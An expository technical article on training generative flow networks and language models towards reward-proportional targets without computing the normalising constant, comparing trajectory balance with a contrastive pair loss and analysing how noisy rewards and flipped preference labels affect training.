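# Training generative models on noisy pairwise comparisons without estimating a normalising constant

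## Normalising constants, comparisons and unreliable rewards

A generative model is a program that produces outputs such as sentences, images or molecules by drawing them at random from a probability distribution. Developers usually fit the distribution to examples first and then adjust it with a reward, a number that scores each output. Many ways of adjusting it involve the normalising constant, a sum over every output the model could produce, which nearly always has too many terms to compute. Some training methods avoid computing the constant by comparing outputs with one another, since it is the same on both sides of a comparison and cancels. These methods learn from the difference between two rewards, or from a label that marks the better output, and such signals are often wrong.

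### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Write π for the model, or policy (the word comes from reinforcement learning), so that π(y) is the probability that it produces output y. Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest average reward, and the best policy by that measure produces its top-scoring output every time. The alternative is to produce every output, each as often as its reward warrants:

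π(y) = R(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of R(y′) over all possible outputs y′.

R(y) is a positive reward and Z is the normalising constant, also called the partition function. Dividing by Z turns the rewards into probabilities that add up to one.

In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) proposed generative flow networks, which learn to sample in this way, with drug discovery in mind. Chemists test molecules in batches and choose them by a cheap score, such as a simulation in place of a laboratory assay, or an assay in place of a clinical trial. If the score is wrong about the top molecule, a batch of near-copies of it is worth very little. In the experiments, the trained policy produced more varied molecules than PPO, a standard reward-maximising algorithm. The average similarity between two of its 1,000 best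 molecules was 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Using the formula directly requires computing Z, a sum over every possible output. A toy language of 1,000 words has 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ ten-word sentences, and a computer scoring a billion of them per second would need more than two thousand times the age of the universe to finish. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and continuations 40 tokens long, which gives about 10¹⁸⁸ possible sequences. The molecule task of Bengio and colleagues had up to 10¹⁶ states, so evaluating them all at a million per second could take about three centuries. To check that their policy matched R(y)/Z, they had to use a four-dimensional grid with eight cells per side, where Z is a sum of 4,096 numbers.

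*Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (2012) proves that computing the normalising constant Z is NP-hard when the outputs are cycles through a set of points. The proof chooses the weights so that a tour of all the points along permitted links outweighs all other cycles combined. Computing Z would then solve the classic hard problem of deciding whether such a tour exists. The result holds even when drawing a cycle uniformly at random is easy.

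### What the ratios determine

Suppose that a model can produce only three outputs, A, B and C.

| Output | Reward R | Target probability R/Z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| B | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| C | 5 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

Here Z = 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. Now forget Z and keep only ratios. C should appear 5/2 times as often as B, because (5/Z) ÷ (2/Z) = 5/2 whatever Z is. In logarithms, which most of the training losses use, the same step reads

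log π(C) − log π(B) = (log 5 − log Z) − (log 2 − log Z) = log 5 − log 2 ≈ 0.92.

The ratios alone do not determine the probabilities, but the three probabilities must also sum to one. B is twice as probable as A and C is five times as probable as A, so 8π(A) = 1 and π(A) = 1/8. This gives the normalising constant, 8, without a separate estimate. A language model's probabilities sum to one by construction, because at every step it picks a token from a list of probabilities that add to one. If training gets all the ratios right, it therefore gets the whole distribution right.

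Multiplying every reward in the example by ten does not change their ratios, so comparisons determine the rewards only up to a common factor. The comparisons must also link all the outputs. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough, because multiplying the two ratios gives the ratio of A to C, but comparing only A with B leaves C's share undetermined.

The trick is much older than language models. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe it in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves between outputs by accepting or rejecting each proposed move according to a ratio. If the algorithm proposes moves from B to C and from C to B equally often, it always accepts a move from B to C, because 5/2 exceeds one, and accepts a move from C to B with probability 2/5. In the long run it spends 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8 of its time on A, B and C. Each new sample needs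 many steps, whereas a trained policy does the extra computation once, during training, and then samples in a single pass.

Z can also be eliminated without comparisons. Dai and Du point out that one can fit a policy by minimising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target, which is the average of log π(y) − log(R(y)/Z) over outputs drawn from the policy. Here log Z is a constant added to the loss, so it doesn't affect where the minimum lies. The well-known drawback is noisy gradients, at least for discrete outputs such as text.

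### A target for models that already work

For language models, pure proportionality to a reward is rarely what developers want. A pretrained model has learned grammar and a great deal else that the reward does not measure. So they keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy π_ref, and look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference and β > 0 sets the charge for drifting. For a prompt x, the solution is

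π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is because the objective, written in terms of π*, equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = π*. The reward r can now be negative, because exp(r/β) is always positive. Everything in the previous section carries over with π_ref exp(r/β) in place of R. Increasing β reduces the influence of the reward and keeps the policy closer to the reference. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β, so its β is one over the β here.

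Z now differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and β = 0.5. On an easy prompt, where the reference policy is right 90% of the time, Z(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 × e² ≈ 6.75. On a hard one, where it is right 1% of the time, Z(x) ≈ 1.06. Comparing two answers to the same prompt still removes Z(x), but the two constants don't cancel in a comparison between an answer to the easy prompt and an answer to the hard one.

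One could try to estimate each Z(x) from samples. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives Z for a reweighted language model as the average weight of outputs drawn from the original model, which here is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Estimating this average from samples works on the two prompts above, but it works badly when rare outputs carry most of the weight. If we lower β to 0.05 and one answer in a million is correct, a correct answer has weight e²⁰, about 485 million, and Z(x) is about 486. A thousand samples will contain no correct answer 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will then be 1.

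### Preferences instead of scores

Often nobody has a numerical reward at all, only judgments that one output is better than another. The standard bridge from judgments to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Its assumption is that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function.

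Two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to win, and an output with a much higher reward than the other wins almost every time. If r is the logarithm of R, the formula simplifies to R(y₁)/(R(y₁) + R(y₂)). In the three-output example, C beats B with probability 5/7, C beats A with probability 5/6, and B beats A with probability 2/3.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Preferences, like ratios, therefore determine r only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't matter if we only want the target distribution, because Z(x) absorbs it. Direct preference optimisation, which has its own section below, relies on this fact.

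The model can be false, and we can check it by comparing odds. If C beats B at odds of 5 to 2 and B beats A at 2 to 1, the model implies that C beats A at 5 to 1, the product of the two. If judges prefer C to B, B to A and A to C, no rewards can fit their preferences.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Statisticians encountered Z when fitting models to data. Their most flexible models assigned each point y a positive weight φ(y), but these weights did not necessarily sum to one. The model was therefore unnormalised, whereas in the problems above the policy is normalised by construction and the target is unnormalised.

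Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, use a bell curve of unknown width to show why Z cannot be left out of the fit. The height of the curve before normalisation is exp(−x²/2s²), where s is the width. Without the term for Z, the likelihood keeps improving as s grows, however narrowly the data are spread, because a wider curve is higher everywhere except at its centre. The term for Z penalises width, so an error in approximating it can move the best-fitting s.

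*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) treats fitting as classification. It trains a logistic regression to distinguish the data from samples of a distribution q whose density is known exactly. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives odds of p(y)/q(y) that y is a data point, where p is the distribution behind the data. If p is modelled as φ(y)/Z, the regression can fit log Z as another parameter. Ordinary maximum likelihood can't do this, because shrinking Z raises the likelihood without limit. Here, a smaller Z also raises the classifier's odds that samples from q are data, which increases the loss on those samples.

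In the example, the known distribution q determines the missing scale. If the data follow the target and q picks A, B and C equally often, C makes up 5/8 of the data and 1/3 of the contrast samples. The correct odds that a C came from the data rather than from q are therefore 15 to 8. The model with φ(C) = 5 gives odds of (5/Z) ÷ (1/3) = 15/Z, which is correct only when Z = 8.

In *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, Ceylan and Gutmann (2018) removed the extra parameter. They made each contrast sample by slightly perturbing a data point, and trained the classifier to identify the original in each pair. If perturbing u₁ into u₂ is as likely as the reverse, the model's probability that u₁ is the original is σ(log φ(u₁) − log φ(u₂)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log φ as the reward. Z cancels, so the method recovers the log density only up to an additive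 constant.

Cancelling Z did not by itself make the estimates more accurate. In the simulations, the older method was more accurate on a Gaussian model, and the two methods were about equally accurate on a second model once there was enough data. When the data lay on a thin ring, the conditional version had about a tenth of the older method's error. Ceylan and Gutmann attribute this to the location of the contrast samples. The older method's samples landed mostly inside the ring, where they were too easy to distinguish from the data, while the conditional version's perturbed samples landed near the data.

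In the names of these methods, "noise" means the contrast samples, which the statistician deliberately draws from a known distribution. In the rest of the discussion, it means errors in rewards and labels.

### How a reward can be wrong

A reward may be noisy, with errors that average to zero. Averaging repeated measurements removes this kind of error, and so does training on enough samples, provided that the loss uses the reward in the form in which the errors average to zero. Losses for the target R(y)/Z generally use log R. Suppose that B, with a true reward of 2, scores 1 half the time and 3 the other half. The average score is correct, but the average of log 1 and log 3 is about log 1.73, not log 2. A policy that fits the average log reward will produce B with probability 0.224 instead of 0.25, and more data will not correct this. The target with exp(r/β) avoids this particular problem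 when the errors in r average to zero, because its logarithm uses r/β, where the errors still average to zero.

Labels have a different kind of error, a flip, in which a preference is recorded the wrong way round. The flip rate ε is the probability of this error. Flips are distinct from upsets, in which a judge sincerely prefers the output with the lower reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model a judge will prefer B to C two times in seven, and those judgments carry correct information about how close the two rewards are. With ε = 0.1, C appears to beat B with probability 0.9 × 5/7 + 0.1 × 2/7 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.71, so someone who takes the labels at face value will infer a reward ratio of about 2.04 when the true ratio is 2.5. Flips at a fixed rate pull every comparison towards even odds, but they do not change which output is more likely to win as long as ε is below one half.

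Systematic errors depend on some property of the prompt or the output. For example, a checker may reject correct answers in an unexpected format, or a reward model may score long replies too highly. If a scorer gives B a reward of 4 every time, the target becomes 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and drawing more samples doesn't correct the mistake. The learned score in the molecule experiments of Bengio and colleagues had errors of this kind. It came from a neural network with a mean squared error of 0.6 on test molecules, so it was typically off by about 0.8 on a scale where most scores lay between 0 and 10. A fixed network repeats the same error for the same molecule, so scoring the molecule again doesn't help. Scatter and systematic error can also occur together. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer whose marks for the same output vary between runs and which also misjudges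 text unlike ordinary language.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes any systematic error that affects both scores equally. If a scorer rates every answer to a prompt two points too high, the two points cancel when one score is subtracted from another, just as log Z(x) does. Errors that differ between the two answers remain.

### Bias and instability

Wrong signals can bias training or make it unstable. Training is biased if the policy it would reach on average, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation, is the wrong one. It is unstable if high variance, divergence or collapse keeps it from reaching that policy, whether the policy is right or wrong. Larger batches and smaller steps can help with instability, but they don't reduce bias and can make biased training reach the wrong policy more reliably.

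Sampling can be biased even when the reward is correct. Bengio and colleagues proved that if a policy builds molecules piece by piece and treats each order of assembly as a separate output, it ends up sampling a molecule y in proportion to n(y)R(y), where n(y) is the number of orders that lead to y. In the three-output example, suppose there are three ways to build B and one way each to build A and C. The weights for A, B and C become 1, 6 and 5, so B appears half the time instead of a quarter. The training curve can still look normal. For real molecules the distortion can grow exponentially with size, because large molecules have many more orders of assembly.

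Learning the normalising constant can itself make training unstable. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a language model towards a reward-based distribution, using a small neural network to predict log Z(x) for each prompt. The loss is a form of trajectory balance, a squared error that the next section derives. Liu and colleagues examined the public log of one such training run. The size of the gradient was a million or more in 55 of the 421 steps, with a peak near 10¹⁷, whereas they report an average of 0.24 for a common reward-maximising method. They attribute the instability to a mismatch in starting points. The policy starts as a capable model that needs only slight changes, while the network for Z starts with random weights and has a few hundred steps to learn a complicated function of the prompt.

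They also replaced the network's output with random numbers, and average accuracy on mathematics problems was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned output. The gap is too small to say that random numbers are better, but the result makes it doubtful that the network had learned anything useful. It is less clear how much the violent gradients harm training. *FlowRL* outperformed three reward-maximising methods on mathematics at two model sizes in its original evaluation, so training can apparently succeed despite them. But the same method failed to converge on the larger mixture-of-experts models that Liu and colleagues tried, which activate only part of the network for each token.

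## Comparing residuals in generative flow networks

The loss that produced the very large gradients in the *FlowRL* training log comes from generative flow networks, which Bengio and colleagues developed to sample molecules. In that setting there are no prompts and Z is a single number, so it is easier to see how an error in Z affects training and what changes when the loss compares two samples instead.

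### Trajectory balance

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an output through a series of choices, such as which fragment to add to a molecule or which word to add to a sentence. The name comes from picturing water that enters pipes at the empty object, splits at every choice and leaves at the finished outputs. If the amount leaving at each output y equals its reward R(y), the amount entering must equal the sum of all the rewards, Z. A drop that takes each branch with probability proportional to the branch's flow then ends up at y with probability R(y)/Z.

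The first training losses for these networks checked the flow one junction at a time, so information about a reward had to travel back through a long construction over many updates. Malkin, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a condition on the whole sequence of choices. If there is only one way to build each output, as with text written from left to right, the condition is Z π(y) = R(y). The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

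loss(y) = (log Z_θ + log π(y) − log R(y))² = (f(y) + log Z_θ)².

Z_θ is a trainable estimate of Z, and f(y) = log π(y) − log R(y) is the residual of y. When the policy matches its target, every residual equals −log Z.

If several sequences lead to the same output, the residual needs one more term. Malkin and colleagues add a backward policy, a set of probabilities for the ways of taking an output apart, and subtract the logarithm of the probability it gives the sequence. This removes the miscounting described earlier, where having three sequences that build B tripled its weight. A backward policy that treats the three sequences equally assigns each a third of B's reward of 2, so their shares sum to 2. The derivations below assume one sequence per output, but they also hold for the longer residual.

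Malkin and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every sequence, the policy samples in proportion to R. Reducing the average loss to zero therefore gives the right policy, provided that the training samples come from a distribution that assigns every sequence a positive probability.

### What an error in log Z does

Take the three outputs with rewards 1, 2 and 5, and an untrained policy that produces each of them a third of the time. For a sampled output y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's parameters is

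2 (f(y) + log Z_θ) ∇log π(y).

Each training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the probability of y when f(y) + log Z_θ is negative and lowers it when the sum is positive. The table gives the size and direction of this push, −(f(y) + log Z_θ), for three choices of the constant.

| Output | Residual f | Push with log Z_θ = 0 | Push after subtracting the mean residual | Push with the true log Z = 2.08 |
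|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.10 | +1.10 | −0.77 | −0.98 |
| B | −1.79 | +1.79 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| C | −2.71 | +2.71 | +0.84 | +0.63 |

With log Z_θ at 0, training raises the probability of every output the policy samples, including A, which is already more than twice as common as it should be. Subtracting the mean residual, −1.87, lowers A's probability, raises C's and barely changes B's.

On samples from the current policy, an error in log Z adds variance to the step but no bias. The constant contributes 2 log Z_θ times the average of ∇log π(y), and that average is Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0 because the probabilities always sum to one. If the policy has one adjustable score per output (a logit), the average step on C's score is 0.56 times the learning rate in both versions, but its variance is 24 times larger with log Z_θ = 0.

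In reinforcement learning, a constant like this is called a baseline, and *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) shows that training log Z_θ amounts to keeping one. A gradient step with learning rate λ changes log Z_θ to (1 − 2λ) log Z_θ + 2λ(−f̄), where f̄ is the mean residual of the batch, which is a running average of −f̄. For a fixed policy, this average settles below the true log Z by the KL divergence of the policy from the target. For the uniform policy, it settles at 2.08 − 0.21 = 1.87. The gap closes as the policy improves, if the average updates fast enough. Malkin and colleagues found it helpful to train log Z_θ with a higher learning rate than the policy.

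The argument does not hold for samples that the current policy did not produce. Training often uses such off-policy samples, either by reusing outputs from a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples, or by adding random ones so that the policy explores. If the samples follow a distribution μ, an error e in log Z_θ adds 2e Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y) to the expected gradient. This sum is generally not zero, and it points in the direction that makes these samples more probable. Gradient descent therefore pushes the policy towards imitating them when Z_θ is too small and away from them when Z_θ is too large, whatever the rewards are.

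Suppose the buffer holds A, B and C equally often and log Z_θ is stuck at 0. The policy that minimises the loss then produces them with probabilities of about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.43, instead of the correct 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. If log Z_θ keeps learning, this bias is temporary, because the loss can reach zero only with the right policy and the right constant. The bias is more worrying when there are many constants to learn. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) trained a network to assign a program's operations to several processors. Each program has its own Z, and they warn that a wrong estimate of log Z can change the direction of the gradient. A network that predicted log Z for each program performed poorly when the values differed a lot between programs.

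### The pair loss

The constant is the same for all outputs, so it drops out of the difference between two residuals. Squaring the difference gives the pair loss, which Kwon and colleagues call contrastive trajectory balance:

(f(y₁) − f(y₂))² = [log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]².

The average loss is minimised only when π(y) = R(y)/Z, provided that R is positive everywhere and π has full support. If π(y) = R(y)/Z, every residual is −log Z and every pair has zero loss. Conversely, suppose the average loss over pairs from π is zero. Each pair's loss is a square and so can't be negative, which means it must be zero for every pair π can produce. Since π has full support, this covers all pairs. All residuals then equal some constant c, so π(y) = eᶜR(y). Summing over y gives 1 = eᶜZ, and therefore π(y) = R(y)/Z.

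The policy needs full support, because a policy that produces A a third of the time, B two thirds of the time and C never has equal residuals on A and B, and so has zero pair loss. A language model technically meets this condition because it gives every sequence some probability, but a sequence's probability may be far too small for training ever to sample it.

For two independent samples from π, expanding the square gives

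E[(f(y₁) − f(y₂))²] = 2E[f²] − 2(E[f])² = 2 Var(f).

Minimising the pair loss therefore means minimising the variance of the residuals. In the example with the uniform policy, the variance is 0.434 and the average loss over the nine ordered pairs is 0.869. This objective is older than trajectory balance. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proposed half the variance of f, which they call the log-variance loss, for approximating probability distributions with an unknown normalising constant. Zhang and colleagues arrived at the same idea in their scheduling work. They noted that −f(y) is a single-sample estimate of log Z, and trained the policy until all the estimates agreed.

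The equivalence also holds exactly within a batch. For N samples with residuals fᵢ and mean residual f̄, the squared differences over all N² ordered pairs add up to 2N Σ (fᵢ − f̄)². Comparing all pairs is therefore the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the batch mean from each residual and summing the squares.

#### The expected gradient

Training software computes the gradient with the sampled outputs held fixed, so it ignores the effect of the parameters on which outputs come up. (Richter and colleagues point out that the results below fail if one differentiates through the sampling as well.) The reward doesn't depend on the parameters, so ∇f = ∇log π, and the gradient for one pair is

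2 (f(y₁) − f(y₂)) (∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)).

The second bracket has two terms. Swapping y₁ and y₂ turns one into the other, so they contribute equally on average, and the expected gradient is

4 E[(f(y) − E[f]) ∇log π(y)].

Kwon and colleagues print this formula with a 2 in place of the 4 because their derivation leaves out the half of the update that comes from y₂. The example confirms the 4, since the average step on C's score over the nine pairs is 1.12 times the learning rate, twice the 0.56 of trajectory balance. *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) also has the factor of 4, in a theorem for the more general case where an output can be built in several ways. The discrepancy amounts to a change of learning rate and does not affect the optimum.

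The expectation in the formula is the gradient of KL(π ‖ R/Z), the divergence of the policy from its target. The expected gradient of the pair loss is therefore four times this gradient, and that of trajectory balance is twice it. On fresh samples, the two losses move the policy in the same direction on average. Apart from this difference in scale, they can differ only in how much individual steps vary.

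How much they scatter depends on the baseline. In a single pair, the residual of one sample serves as the baseline for the other. In a batch, Richter and colleagues show that the log-variance gradient is identical to a leave-one-out estimator, which was already in use and compares each residual with the mean of all the others:

(1/N) Σ (fᵢ − mean of the other residuals) ∇log π(yᵢ).

Leaving out the sample's own residual keeps the baseline independent of that sample, so the baseline introduces no bias. Reinforce leave-one-out uses the same technique to train language models. A mean over many samples is also a steadier baseline than a single partner, because its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Richter and colleagues calculated the best baseline of this type and proved that, under mild conditions, the mean residual is relatively close to it when the policy is very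 far from the target or very near it.

An appendix to *Trajectory balance* shows that, near the target, the gradients of these losses also have lower variance than those of the plainest estimator, which uses f with no baseline. In the example, once the policy is correct, the plain estimator still pushes each sampled output up by 2.08, and the pushes cancel only on average. Subtracting the true log Z or the mean residual makes each push zero.

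### Missing modes

Kwon and colleagues say that the pair loss preserves the "mode-covering" property of generative flow networks, which means finding all the regions of high reward (modes) instead of settling on a few. This is true at the minimum of the loss, where the policy matches R/Z and gives each mode its proportionate probability. It is doubtful during training on the policy's own samples, because the expected gradient there is that of the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ R/Z). This divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, so an output that the policy almost never produces has almost no weight.

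A policy can have a low average pair loss even if it almost never produces the best output, C. Suppose a policy produces C once in a million samples and otherwise produces A and B in the correct ratio of 1 to 2. The residual of C differs from the other two by 14.3, but only about two pairs in a million contain exactly one C, so the average pair loss is 0.0004. The uniform policy's loss is 0.87, about two thousand times larger, even though that policy is much closer to the target (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability is 0.29, compared with 0.625). With batches of 64, the first C would appear after more than 15,000 batches on average, and until then the training signal would not show that C was missing.

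A low average loss on the policy's own samples therefore does not guarantee that the policy is close to its target. However, if the largest and smallest residuals differ by w, every probability is within a factor of eʷ of the correct one, because the ratios of π(y) to R(y)/Z average to 1 under the target distribution and so cannot all lie above 1 or all below it. Da Silva and colleagues prove a similar bound for a model that combines several networks. They show that the KL divergences in the two directions add up to at most the sum of the networks' values of w. Such bounds are hard to check in practice, since w depends on outputs that nobody has sampled.

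Coverage has to come from the choice of training samples. If C makes up a third of a replay buffer, the average pair loss of the same collapsed policy is about 91, and the push on C is more than 200,000 times stronger than on the policy's own samples. The pair loss suits off-policy training because the right policy gives zero loss on any pair. Methods that minimise the reverse KL divergence directly must reweight off-policy samples by the ratio of the two distributions, and these weights can vary wildly. Whitammer and colleagues found that off-policy training of generative flow networks avoids this problem and helps most when the target has many modes. In their main experiments, Kwon and colleagues took 4 of the 12 samples in each batch from a buffer of earlier high-reward outputs, so the variety they report cannot be credited to the pair loss alone.

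Another option is to change the shape of the loss. In *f-Trajectory Balance*, Fawkes and Hartford (2026) prove that every smooth convex penalty on Δ = log π(y) − log(R(y)/Z) with its minimum at zero corresponds to a divergence whose gradient equals the penalty's expected gradient on the policy's own samples. The squared penalty Δ²/2 gives the reverse KL divergence. The penalty e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1 gives the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target instead of the policy and so heavily penalises missing modes. For the policy that produces C once in a million samples, the squared penalty on C is 89 and the exponential one is about 625,000. The exponential penalty is large enough to matter even after multiplying by one in a million. But it produces rare, very large updates that occur only when C is sampled, so samples that include C are still needed. Fawkes and Hartford replace log Z with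 the constant that minimises the penalty over the batch, which for the squared penalty comes from the mean residual.

They tested the family on a grid with a high-reward region in each corner. The forward KL loss and an intermediate one found all four regions and fitted the distribution faster than trajectory balance, while a loss on the opposite side of the squared one got stuck in the first region it found. On a harder molecule task, training was stable only with losses close to the squared one, but a small shift towards coverage still produced more diverse molecules. The same trade-off between variety and reward appeared in language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems with samples 50 steps out of date.

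### Relatives of the pair loss

Da Silva and colleagues published the loss two years before Kwon and colleagues, under the name contrastive balance, for a different purpose. In their setting, several organisations with private data each train a generative flow network on their own reward, and a central server must sample in proportion to the product of the rewards without seeing any of them. The networks' own normalising constants do not give the constant of the product, but the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the combined model is the product of their ratios under the individual models. Comparing pairs of construction sequences is therefore enough to train the combined model.

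Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, derived a closely related loss as a simpler replacement for PPO, which developers have long used to train language models. In round t, their target is π_t(y | x) exp(ηr(x, y))/Z(x), where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. They solve this formula for the reward, take the difference between two answers to the same prompt so that Z(x) disappears, and fit the policy by least squares:

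[(1/η)(log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x)/π_t(y′ | x))) − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))]².

With η = 1/β and π_t as the reference policy, this is the pair loss multiplied by β². However, the reference changes because each round starts from the previous result. The exponential factors accumulate, and after T exact rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(Tηr). In the three-output example with r = log R, η = 1 and a uniform start, C's share is 0.625 after the first round, 0.83 after the second and 0.93 after the third. REBEL therefore moves towards the single best output, unless the reward includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. On a summarisation task with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues report better results than PPO and several other methods, without the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

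Fawkes and Hartford point out that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, also used a batch-mean version to train its large commercial models Kimi K1.5 and K2, with a squared loss that replaces β log Z(x) with the average reward of the answers to a prompt. The full batch estimate is the mean of r − β log(π/π_old), where π_old is the policy that generated the answers. The second term is zero while π equals π_old and stays small when β is small, so the average reward is then close to the full estimate.

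### Prompts

With prompts, the residual at the optimum is −log Z(x), so it is constant only among answers to the same prompt. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, Z(x) was 6.75 for the easy prompt and 1.06 for the hard one. An optimal policy therefore has a residual of −1.91 on answers to the easy prompt and −0.06 on answers to the hard one. Pairing an answer from each gives a loss of 3.4 instead of zero, and the resulting step raises the probability of the easy prompt's answer and lowers the hard prompt's, whether or not the answers are correct.

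Such a mismatched partner acts like a wrong value of log Z. On fresh samples it is only a bad baseline, and its unwanted effects on the policy cancel on average. On replayed samples they don't cancel, and the policy drifts towards the stored answers for easy prompts and away from those for hard ones. Restricting pairs to a single prompt removes both problems, but requires the policy to generate at least two answers to every prompt. The issue doesn't arise in the molecule task, which has no prompts, or in Kwon and colleagues' language model task, which uses one fixed prompt.

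Learning Z(x) requires only one answer per prompt, which is useful when generating more would take a lot of compute or when the data set has no others. *FlowRL* learns Z(x), with the mixed results described earlier.

Z(x) can also be useful in its own right. If a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the reference policy is correct with probability p, then Z(x) = 1 − p + p e^(1/β), and so

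p = (Z(x) − 1)/(e^(1/β) − 1).

An accurate Z(x) therefore measures how hard a prompt is. PACED-RL, a training method for language models, uses the learned constant to choose which prompts to train on. If the model always or never answers a prompt correctly, every answer gets the same reward, so the model learns little from a loss that compares rewards. When the model generates many answers to each prompt anyway, their average reward contains much the same information, but a network for Z can estimate the difficulty before the model generates any.

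### Experiments without noise

Kwon and colleagues compared the losses on a molecule task. A small recurrent network builds each molecule from up to ten fragments, chosen from a list of ten that includes a carbon atom and a benzene ring. The reward is exp(QED), where QED scores a molecule's resemblance to known drugs from 0 to 1. Invalid molecules get a minimum reward of 0.001. Training lasted 1,500 steps with batches of 64. The pair loss converged quickly and stably and found a larger number of distinct molecules than the other methods, including more with a QED above 0.7. Two methods that estimate flows at intermediate steps also converged faster than trajectory balance.

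Trajectory balance was very sensitive to the initial value of Z. Kwon and colleagues write that it did not converge from 0 and began to converge only from 10, the value they used for the comparison. These must be values of log Z, since the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Both are far too low. There are about 10¹⁰ possible strings of ten fragments, so log Z is above 16 even if nearly all of them are invalid, and between 23 and 24 if nearly all are valid. Starting from 0, training pushes up the probability of every molecule it samples, good or bad, and the differences between molecules are small compared with this push.

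The result may reflect this starting value more than trajectory balance in general. Kwon and colleagues give one learning rate, 0.0005, and do not mention a higher one for log Z. If they used Adam, the most common optimiser, each parameter moved by roughly the learning rate per step, so log Z_θ could have moved by less than 1 in the whole run. It needed to move by at least 6, even from the better starting value.

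The main measure, average QED, is also an imperfect test of whether a policy matches its target. A reward of exp(QED) makes the best molecule at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the worst valid one, so a correct policy would still produce many mediocre molecules. A policy that concentrated too much on the best molecules would score higher than a correct one.

The comparison by da Silva and colleagues avoids both weaknesses. They measured the distance between the policy's distribution and the exact target during training, on five tasks small enough to allow this. The pair loss converged fastest on three tasks and matched a method that balances flows step by step on the other two. On one task, choosing 8 items from 10 types with repeats, they also varied the learning rate of log Z_θ, and the pair loss beat trajectory balance at every rate they tried. They attribute the advantage to having fewer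 quantities to learn, but the pair loss has only one fewer than trajectory balance, log Z_θ. A likelier reason is that log Z_θ lags behind the policy. Da Silva and colleagues mixed random choices into the training samples, and on such samples an outdated log Z_θ causes bias as well as variance. The pair loss avoids this problem because it doesn't use log Z_θ.

None of this requires pairs. When Kwon and colleagues replaced log Z_θ with the mean or the median residual of the batch in their language-model experiments, both versions did about as well as the pair loss, and all three found far more variety than trajectory balance. The mean version must perform like the pair loss because the two losses differ only by a constant factor. Pairs become useful when a designer wants to treat some comparisons differently, for instance by dropping a pair whose observed rewards are too close for a noisy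 scorer to tell apart.

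## Masking pairs whose rewards are close

Each comparison in the pair loss uses two rewards, so it includes the errors of both. Kwon and colleagues were concerned that this would amplify noise, so they added a rule that ignores a pair when its two observed rewards are close. The rule works well against some kinds of error, has no effect on others, and adds an error of its own.

### How noise enters the pair loss

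Suppose that a scorer returns log R(y) + η instead of log R(y), where η is a fresh random error with mean zero and variance s². The observed residual is then f(y) − η, and the expected loss for a pair is

E[(f(y₁) − η₁ − f(y₂) + η₂)²] = (f(y₁) − f(y₂))² + 2s².

The extra 2s² does not depend on the policy, so the optimum and the expected gradient stay the same. Individual steps become noisier, however, because each output's update is proportional to the observed difference between two residuals. The error in that difference has variance 2s², compared with s² for trajectory balance. When s = 0.3, the error has a standard deviation of 0.42. These errors keep changing the policy even when it is exactly right.

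Most of the doubling disappears when the loss includes every pair in a batch, as in the method of Kwon and colleagues. The push on an output then depends on the gap between its residual and the mean of the others, whose errors largely average out. The variance of the error in this gap is s² + s²/(N − 1), where N is the batch size, or 1.09s² for their batches of 12. The amplification that motivated the mask is therefore only about 9% in practice, compared with 100% for a single pair.

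An error that multiplies both rewards by the same factor cancels in the pair loss, just as Z does. A learned log Z can absorb a fixed factor too, but it lags behind if the factor drifts during training. Drift also affects the pair loss if it compares a new reward with one stored before the factor changed.

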